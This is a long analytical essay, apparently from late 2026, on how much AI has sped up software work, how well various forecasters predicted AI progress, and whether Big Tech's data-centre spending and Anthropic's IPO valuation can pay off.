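This is strong evidence that developers don't soon have to undo most of the code AI produces, but weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much done. Developers with a target for pull requests can meet it partly by splitting their work into smaller ones, and a change can be pointless without being bad enough to revert. Somebody also has to review each change, so the firm may have moved some of the work from writing code to reviewing it.

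The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

A simple model shows how such a large gain can shrink. Suppose a release involves coding and other work, such as deciding what to build, testing and getting approval, and AI speeds up only the coding. If coding originally takes a share *f* of the total time and becomes 2.8 times as fast, the new total is

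1 − *f* + *f*/2.8.

A 30% rise in releases means that each takes 1/1.3, or 77%, of the old time. That happens when *f* is about 0.36. With that share, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work would take as long as before. But if AI raised coding output by 180% and also made the other work twice as fast, releases would rise by more than 120%. The true share is unknown, and the 180% was the largest effect that the economists found, so these numbers only illustrate how a bottleneck works.

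### Which gaps are closing?

AI does best at work where errors show up quickly and automatically, as when a software test fails or a program crashes, because it can then try again without involving anyone. When a person has to judge the result, the effort of checking limits how much work is worth handing over. Even good, checked output adds little if the next stage can't use it yet, as with code that is waiting for approval. Most tests of AI measure only the AI's part of the work and leave out these later stages.

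Agents are completing realistic tasks more often. The best completion rate on the freelance projects rose about sixfold in less than a year, OpenAI's figures at least doubled in seven months, and METR's ratings of evaluation design improved. AI is still well short of a good employee in all three cases, but the Remote Labor Index's 2.5% is out of date as a limit on what AI can do. Of the three, only OpenAI's figures can be roughly compared with the pace of METR's curve, and they suggest that practical ability is rising more slowly.

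The gap in reliability has lasted longer. Consistency improved little over two years of better models, and the slow growth in OpenAI's 80% horizon suggests that this continued into autumn 2026. The evidence doesn't show that the gap is permanent, especially as developers have had more reason to pursue high average scores than consistent behaviour. For now, its main effect is that people still have to review the AI's work, so their time limits how much of it a firm can use.

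Better coding alone won't remove the bottlenecks elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest here, although a software firm can reorganise much faster than a hospital or an air traffic authority, and AI may learn to do some of the testing and reviewing. Demand is harder to automate. Downloads didn't keep up with releases, and people don't have more time to try programs just because AI writes them faster.

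## Whose forecasts came closest?

Much of the record of AI forecasting since 2020 consists of forecasts of test scores, because anyone can check them, though scores may be a poor guide to ordinary work. Most groups expected scores to rise more slowly than they did. Forecasts of what people would do with the technology have a more mixed record, and a sceptic's forecasts about robots and driverless cars were more accurate than the industry's.

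### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned the forecasting site Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress, with cash prizes. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) checked where each true value fell within the range that Metaculus's combined forecast had given. The forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated both the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but that error was small enough to be due to chance.

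Prieto has doubts about some of the questions. Those on computing power were mostly about supercomputers that do little AI work, and paper counts over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on real growth. The combined forecast only narrowly beat one that treats every answer in the allowed range as equally likely. Most of the questions were settled before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after, so the economic ones covered almost none of the revenue that AI has since brought in.

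The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its 169 participants were specialists in these fields or superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. The organiser later scored the 38 of its 172 questions that had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to four AI results that came true:

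| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour the specialists' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But language models improved faster than expected, which probably explains all four. Counted as a single piece of evidence, the results favour that view by only about 3 to 1.

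Both groups expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so neither was pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions they were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This supports extrapolation only a little, since the rule did well partly because many of the questions were about quantities that change more slowly than AI scores.

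### A survey about 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast where AI would stand a year later in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI trends. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
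| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks very accurate, but OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which made forecasting easier for people who answered later. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, o3's score of 24% was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement.

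Percentage points can also hide the size of an error, so the odds of success, as used in Nguyen and Fithian's model, are a fairer measure. On SWE-bench, respondents expected the odds to rise 2.9-fold from o3's level, and they rose 1.7-fold. On Cybench, respondents expected a threefold rise, but the odds rose 8.5-fold, a much larger error. Epoch AI attributes this to some respondents not extrapolating existing trends and others thinking companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

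Respondents expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the true level at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19 billion.

The AI Digest found most of these forecasters through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were not a representative sample. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Yet even this group underestimated revenue by half. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did. Their enthusiasm did show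 in their forecast of public concern, which they overestimated threefold.

### Todd's comparison of the groups

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published a broader comparison looking back over 18 months, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and "only a little".

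Todd sits on a panel of experts and forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute polls regularly, and took many of the questions from those polls. Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel, but models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. The panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

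The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and its proof came 28 years before that date. Alpöge guided the work, so the proof may not fit the survey's wording exactly, but the forecast was still far off. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

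Todd blames the misses partly on a reasonable compromise. Early in 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

The comparison has a weakness common to most retrospectives, because the person marking the forecasts also chose them, knowing the results. Todd did include personal failures, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 that may prove too high. But the comparison omits other people who overshot in the same period. For example, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments for a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt conceded that this had not happened, as GPT-5's time horizon was little more than two hours.

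Cotra made one of the more accurate dated forecasts of METR's curve. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6's result, she thought this was much too conservative. METR's November figure was 27 hours, so her first guess seems very good and her correction premature, although that figure comes from a different set of tasks.

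### Company leaders

In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) reports that AI had not reached 90% by September. AI Forecast Ledger, a small tracking site, marks two other predictions for 2025 as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Elon Musk had predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and Sam Altman had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce.

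Musk's prediction plainly failed. Altman's is harder to judge, since he wrote only that agents might do this, and programmers did begin handing work to them that year. By September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year. Amodei was too early, and his measure turned out to mean less than it seemed to. For instance, AI now writes most of Google's production code, but people still have to help with most changes.

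The Ledger counts one success in five settled forecasts. The site collects "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be extreme, so its success rate isn't an estimate of how often company leaders are right. The four failures include Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists, which the site marked without his hedge about the deadline.

Todd suggests correcting for leaders' optimism by expecting something they say will happen in six months to take six to eighteen. This helps with planning the next year or two, but is much less reassuring over longer periods, where a threefold delay can cover almost any outcome. Commenters on *The case for AGI by 2030* quote Amodei's statement that AI may amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly will by 2030. He said this early in 2025, so tripling the time to the end of 2027 would move the date to 2033,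 three years after the date by which he was almost certain it would happen.

### Two sceptics

Ed Zitron has predicted for years that AI would stop improving and that the companies behind it would fail. To avoid picking only his worst predictions, Luu asked ChatGPT to list some without favouring right or wrong ones, then read the original posts and dropped any predictions that no outcome could prove false. A Reddit user had counted against Zitron his claim that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, but Luu left it out because it was almost certain to be true of a company that spends more than it earns.

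Luu found that almost all of the remaining predictions had failed. Zitron said Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini assistant was so unrealistic that the chief executive should be fired, but Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline. He described Meta as "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, but its revenue grew 22% the following year. He thought Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no realistic buyer, but it sold for $60 billion.

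Luu is scathing about Zitron and graded the forecasts alone, but gave the programmer Steve Yegge a good grade using similar methods. Zitron writes as if his forecasts could not fail, which makes his record worse because confident errors count more heavily. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A failed forecast made at 60% confidence therefore gets a penalty of 0.36, and one made at 99% gets 0.98.

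Rodney Brooks is a much better representative of the sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and spaceflight, and he has scored them every year since. Many take the form "no earlier than" some year. Brooks (2026) reviewed them in the middle of this year in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* and judged several before their dates had arrived.

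| Prediction made in 2018 | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028 | Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks no earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one such task |
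| AI's "next big thing" beyond deep learning arrives between 2023 and 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |

Brooks was right that driverless cars would spread slowly, when much of the industry was promising that they would spread fast. He thinks people go wrong by assuming that research, publicity and deployment move at the same speed. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he says his forecasts "held up pretty well" and were, if anything, a little too optimistic.

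The format of Brooks's predictions makes his record look better, though. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if something happens too soon, so an event that never happens counts as a success. Brooks now calls his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic but still expects to mark them as "not wrong". He also scores himself generously by counting language models as the big thing he predicted would come after deep learning. He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the big thing would be, but language models are an odd fit because they are themselves a form of deep learning.

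The hardest case to judge is his prediction that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032. Waymo appears to offer this already. Brooks replies that its cars rely on people who guide them remotely or come out to shut a door that a passenger left open. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many cars needed remote help at once that stationary Waymos blocked junctions. This is a fair objection about the technology, but passengers are riding in cars with nobody at the wheel years before 2032. In his prediction about 50 cities, Brooks relaxes the rule and counts such services as driverless.

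None of this bears directly on how long language models will keep improving. Brooks gives no date for that.

### Kurzweil and the AI Futures Project

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, probably the best-known technological optimist, is often credited with getting 86% of his predictions right. Luu went through the same predictions in 2022 and put the figure at 7%. Most of them were about the years before 2020, but the gap shows how much a forecaster's score can depend on who grades it. Kurzweil's most famous forecast, human-level AI by 2029, is still open. If it comes true, it will be poor evidence for his general method, because the same approach led him to predict in 2001 that human lifespans would be unbounded by 2011.

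The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is easier to check because it attached numbers to particular months. It ended with superintelligence arriving in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that real progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of progress in the scenario took about 18 months. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July. The percentage depends on how they combine the results. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would already have given 75% in February.

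The scenario, which many readers considered absurdly aggressive, predicted a SWE-bench score of 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, and the gap later grew. Todd notes that it predicted the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The project's dates have moved back and forth. By early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo expected AI to automate coding fully in 2029, and Eli Lifland expected it in the early 2030s. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was METR's faster trend. Another was that Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and he now thought a coder able to replace people would need an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three. If the horizon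 doubles every four months, that change of mind alone brings the date forward by about six months.

By August they thought the method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what time horizon full automation of coding would require, or whether any finite one would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. The forecast dates moved slightly earlier.

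In November the forecasts moved earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance before 2029.

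The main reason for the revision was METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI's help has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November, so a large revision is right if the speed-up is real. But the new dates rest largely on METR's one uncertain estimate, which doesn't match Google's experience.

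Many experts similarly pushed their AGI dates back during 2025 and brought them forward early in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but a series of revised dates will usually include one that looks good afterwards. A fair assessment therefore has to score a single published forecast.

### From next year's scores to 2050

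The most careful broad survey of experts gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance of such AI before 2100 and, assuming it arrives, expected it in 2050, while superforecasters expected it in 2047. Together, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039.

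Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Different definitions can't explain much of this gap, because their definition requires AI to beat top experts, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile.

The wording of the panel's question may explain a little of it. The question was when most panellists would *agree* that such AI exists, and someone who expects it in 2045 might also expect five years of argument about whether it counts. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the forum user titotal, showed that answers to an earlier question of this kind can't be treated as the probability of the event itself. The institute corrected its report but maintained that the main findings stood.

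The panel also underestimated near-term progress. In the same survey, experts and superforecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. This does not show that 2050 is too late by a similar proportion.

Two of the records above are evidence against that step. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their views of long-term risk. In the survey about 2025, people who expected machines to surpass all workers by 2030 forecast about as well as people who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that people can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Ege Erdil and Lifland differ mainly over how much we can infer from a high score about replacing workers. If both expect 40% on FrontierMath, a result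 of 40.7% gives us no reason to favour either view.

Naam shows how wide that gap can be. At 80% success, he puts the time horizon in the original AI 2027 scenario at 111 times that of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research, and 114 times for Google's. A forecaster could have predicted every benchmark result correctly and still be very wrong about when AI will do a researcher's job.

The choice of questions also affects the record. Question writers tend to pick benchmarks that developers are working on and that still have room to rise. If they had asked mainly about robots that help people out of bed, the optimists would look much worse. The period is also short and unusually favourable to bold forecasts.

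Repeated underestimates should still change some minds. Someone who expected human-level AI in 2050 because they thought progress in mathematics and programming would be slow has lost much of the reason for that date. The underestimates matter much less to someone who chose it because of unreliable agents, physical work or slow-moving institutions. *2025 in AI predictions* observes that many of the boldest predictions fall due around 2030. The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament falls due then too, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, to which the specialists gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

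## What investors and the public came to expect

Investors also make forecasts, and lose money when they are wrong. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on data centres, equipment, energy and leases, according to Bloomberg. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that about $1.3 trillion of this is for future leases, some of which run for 30 years. Companies report these commitments differently, and some of the money will go on things other than data centres, such as content deals at Alphabet and Amazon.

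Annual capital spending, the money companies put into long-lived assets, is easier to compare with income. For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Together that is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. The spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their businesses no longer bring in enough cash to cover what they are building.

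### What the spending has to earn

Suppose a company spends *P* on assets that last *n* years and wants a return of *r* a year. The cash that the assets must bring in each year is

*P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*)).

This is the formula for repayments on a mortgage. With $740 billion, a 10% return and an asset life of five years, it gives about $195 billion a year. The answer depends heavily on how long the assets last.

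| Assumption | Cash needed each year |
|---|---|
| Five-year life, 10% return | $195 billion |
| Five-year life, no return, only the money back | $148 billion |
| Three-year life, 10% return | $298 billion |
| Ten-year life, 10% return | $120 billion |
| 60% on chips lasting five years, 40% on buildings and power lasting twenty, 10% return | $152 billion for the first five years |

The 60/40 split is only an illustration, but a mix of lifetimes is more realistic than a single one. Chips lose their value quickly as better ones appear, while a building with a good power connection stays useful for decades.

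Some of the $740 billion also has little to do with AI. Amazon's share includes warehouses, and all four companies run ordinary websites and databases in their data centres. The AI spending itself can earn money that isn't reported as AI revenue. If better models help Meta choose advertisements, the gain appears as advertising revenue.

Two other simplifications make the target look easier to reach than it is. The $195 billion is what must remain after paying for electricity, staff and repairs, so sales have to be higher. It also covers only one year's spending. If the four companies spent $740 billion every year, by the fifth year they would need five times the $195 billion, or nearly $1 trillion a year.

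### What AI brings in

The $90 billion in revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had passed by July is an annualised figure, which usually means the latest month multiplied by twelve. For a company that is growing fast, this is much higher than the revenue it took in over the past year. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is about $33 billion in nine months, but the third quarter's pace annualises to about $67 billion.

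Sales through a partner cause another dispute. If a customer pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud provider that keeps $20, the developer might report $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, or $80 of revenue. Accounting rules allow either, depending on who controls the service being sold. The profit is the same, but comparing two developers' revenue is misleading if they follow different conventions.

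The developers' revenue also shouldn't be compared directly with the $195 billion, because other companies own most of the data centres and earn money from Anthropic by renting it computing power. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. At that rate it spends about $24 billion a year. Even if the four companies received all of that and had no running costs, it would be only an eighth of the $195 billion. Other customers have to supply the rest, or Anthropic has to grow enormously.

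The cloud companies are counting partly on growth, and one young company, Anthropic, has promised a large part of the income they expect. It has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, mostly with Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and chip leases could bring its commitments to $750 billion.

Some of these suppliers also own part of their customer. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, its non-voting shares belong mainly to "strategic business partners". In November 2025, for example, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. If Anthropic spent the full $5 billion on that computing power, it would cover a sixth of the bill. Critics of circular deals are right that this sixth is not evidence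 of outside demand. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors, and only money from customers shows that the computing is worth its price.

On that point Anthropic's accounts are fairly reassuring. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and Mowshowitz reports that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) nevertheless calls the company "nowhere near profitable" and cites a loss of $42 billion in 2025. Most of that loss can't have been cash. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it has used only about $10 billion in its history. He attributes a later $80 billion loss to accounting rules that required the company to revalue notes convertible into its shares as the shares became more valuable. Non-cash losses can still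 reflect real costs, such as shares given to staff, but they don't show that Anthropic spends far more than it earns.

### Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and priced its shares on 18 November. It sold 980 million shares at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, which raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). No previous public offering had raised more. The shares opened the next day at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at over $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Within minutes they fell below $100, then steadied at about $97.

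Anthropic's offering covered only about 5% of the company, so a fairly small group of buyers set the price of the whole. The company's implied value rose from under $1.3 trillion at the bottom of the expected price range to $2 trillion at the opening trade, though nobody had learned anything about AI that could justify the change.

At $83 a share, investors were paying about 22 times annualised third-quarter revenue. Mowshowitz gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for that quarter, which makes the price roughly 200 times annualised operating profit. For an investor to earn 10% a year for ten years, Anthropic would have to be worth $3.9 trillion in 2036, assuming it pays no dividends and issues no new shares. If investors then pay 25 times annual profit, Anthropic will need to earn about $156 billion a year, more than Alphabet earned in 2025.

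Anthropic could conceivably earn such profits if AI comes to do a large share of office work and the company keeps a good part of the market. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald told Krudy that the price was "too rich for our tastes", given how little anyone knows about the size of the market or what protects Anthropic from competitors.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was below the earlier trend. Mowshowitz reports that it was 45% higher than the second quarter's. Working backwards, Anthropic must have made about $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $4.7 billion in the first, so growth slowed from nearly 150% a quarter to 45%. Mowshowitz blames some unpopular models, stronger competition from OpenAI and perhaps the summer, and expects growth to pick up again. Even 45% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year. But extending the second quarter's growth rate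 by one quarter would have given about $29 billion instead of $16.8 billion.

### The risks that Anthropic lists

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risk factors. The one that made headlines is that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes a warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls these disclosures unusually candid, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down to sound like a normal company.

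Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, and they lose little by listing too many, so a long list is weak evidence of danger. The financial warnings are more informative because they come with figures. Anthropic must make some minimum payments for computing regardless of demand, and missing certain obligations could put it in default on others. Its customers can often cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted to buy about $10.8 billion of future services, about 2% of the $475 billion that Anthropic has promised to its suppliers.

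Anthropic also warns that it may have to cut its prices. It says it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. Suppose it has revenue of $200 and computing costs of $100, and competition then halves its prices. If customers respond by using 50% more, revenue falls to $150. Computing costs rise to $150 too, unless the models have become cheaper to run. Customers are then getting more AI for less money, but Anthropic has nothing left for staff or profit after paying for computing.

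Models keep getting cheaper to run, so falling prices haven't hurt Anthropic so far. The company has also underestimated how much computing power it would need. But it has to order capacity well before it knows the demand, so it is making the same kind of bet as the cloud companies.

### A change of mood

Professional investors became warier in the autumn. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, a record 38% said companies were investing too much, according to the Reuters report *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026). More than half expected at least one of the giant cloud companies to announce a capital spending cut within six months. The managers named an AI bubble as the biggest "tail risk", meaning an unlikely event that would do great damage. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) adds that only 16%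 wanted companies to raise capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020.

They acted only partly on these opinions. In October the share of managers who held more technology stock than their benchmark exceeded the share who held less by 37 percentage points. By November the difference had dropped to 12 points, the largest monthly fall since 2006. They also held little cash, and just 3% predicted a recession. The survey covered 169 investors with $461 billion, a small part of the world's money, and came out two days before other investors bid up Anthropic's shares.

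Share prices also moved for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. John attributes part of the fall in technology stocks to worries that data-centre spending would slow after the US midterm elections, and Tangermann notes that politicians who campaigned against data centres will soon control Congress. An investor can sell for that reason and still expect METR's curve to keep rising. A fall in share prices is therefore no better a guide to AI progress than a rise.

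### Railways, fibre and Cisco

British railway shares roughly doubled in price between 1843 and 1845, then lost about two thirds of their peak value by 1850. The railways themselves were a success. The network about tripled in length over those seven years, people and goods travelled faster and more cheaply, and passengers got most of the benefit. Investors did worse, because building cost more than promoters had promised and Parliament had approved rival lines that split the traffic.

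The telecoms boom of the late 1990s is a closer parallel, because it rested on an extrapolation. Executives and officials repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In 1998, Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, looked for the source of the figure and found that traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but had since slowed to doubling about once a year. Over three years, doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by nearly 2,000, whereas doubling every year multiplies it by eight. Companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, often with borrowed money, and many went bankrupt when the traffic they expected didn't come. Equipment makers such as Lucent had lent customers money to buy their products, so they lost both the loans and the sales.

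Even a thriving company can be a bad investment. Cisco, which made equipment for directing internet traffic, tripled its annual revenue between 2000 and 2025, yet its share price didn't regain its March 2000 peak until December 2025. Investors who bought at the peak were right about the internet and Cisco's place in it, but the price they paid already included 25 years of growth.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Most of the new fibre lay unused in 2001, while AI developers today complain that they can't get enough chips. But fibre lasts for decades, and the surplus made bandwidth cheap for later companies, including video services that could hardly have existed otherwise. Much of today's money buys chips that may be obsolete in five years, so a crash would leave less for others to use.

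The three cases were all chosen because they ended badly, so we can't use them to estimate how likely a crash is. But they do show that rising capability and use don't guarantee a profit. A better traffic forecast would have saved the fibre companies, whereas Cisco's shareholders lost money because they paid too much for their shares.

### Has the economy gained yet?

The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3% by November 2026. The effect is small relative to the spending because most of the money goes on imported equipment, which doesn't count as American output. If a company spends $100 on a data centre and $70 of that pays for foreign chips, US output rises by $30. Furman puts the gain at about 0.6% once he includes the stock market boom, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more.

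Neither figure measures what AI does for the people who use it. Building a data centre adds to output even if nobody ever uses it. The benefit of using AI should appear as higher productivity, and Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large". His estimate is evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but it is weak evidence about the next ten years, since factories had electric motors for decades before their productivity rose.

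### The claim that 95% of AI projects fail

Sceptics also cite an inflated number. In the summer of 2025, *The GenAI Divide*, a report from Project NANDA, a group linked to the MIT Media Lab, reported that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. Headlines presented this as a 95% failure rate for company pilots, and people still quote it that way.

The researchers had interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses from managers at conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects. Their own figures tell a more mixed story:

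| Share of organisations that had | General chatbots | Tools built for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Looked into them | 80% | 60% |
| Tried a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Put them to successful use | 40% | 5% |

The 5% is a share of all the organisations, including the many that never tried a specialised tool. Of those that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded (5 out of 20), compared with four in five for general chatbots. A project counted as successful only if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so one that produced modest savings would have counted as a failure. The researchers also found that employees at most of the companies were using their own chatbot accounts for work, which wouldn't appear in official project results.

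The sample was too small for a precise figure in any case, since 5% of 52 organisations is two or three. Even if the organisations had been a random sample, which they weren't, the true share could easily have been from about 2% to 15%.

On 19 August 2025, as the report spread, Nvidia's shares fell by 3.5% and those of the software company Palantir by more than 9%. Many journalists blamed the report, though Sam Altman had also said a few days earlier that investors were "overexcited" about AI, and traders were nervous about a coming speech by the head of the US central bank. Nobody can tell how much of the fall each caused. The fall didn't last, and by the end of October Nvidia had become the first company worth $5 trillion.

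Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, and its report recommended tools that remember and learn from feedback. The sceptics' favourite statistic therefore came from people who wanted companies to buy a different sort of AI. It may still be true, but it spread because it suited both its authors and its audience.

The report was probably right that many companies had trouble fitting AI into their work in early 2025. But that description doesn't seem to fit 2026, given Anthropic's $13.1 billion of usage-based sales in six months. Firms can waste money for a while, but customers who can stop at any time and instead multiply their spending presumably think they are getting something for it.

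### What the public expects

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. Earlier that year, Pew found that 34% of adults had tried ChatGPT, about twice the share in 2023, and the figure has very likely risen since.

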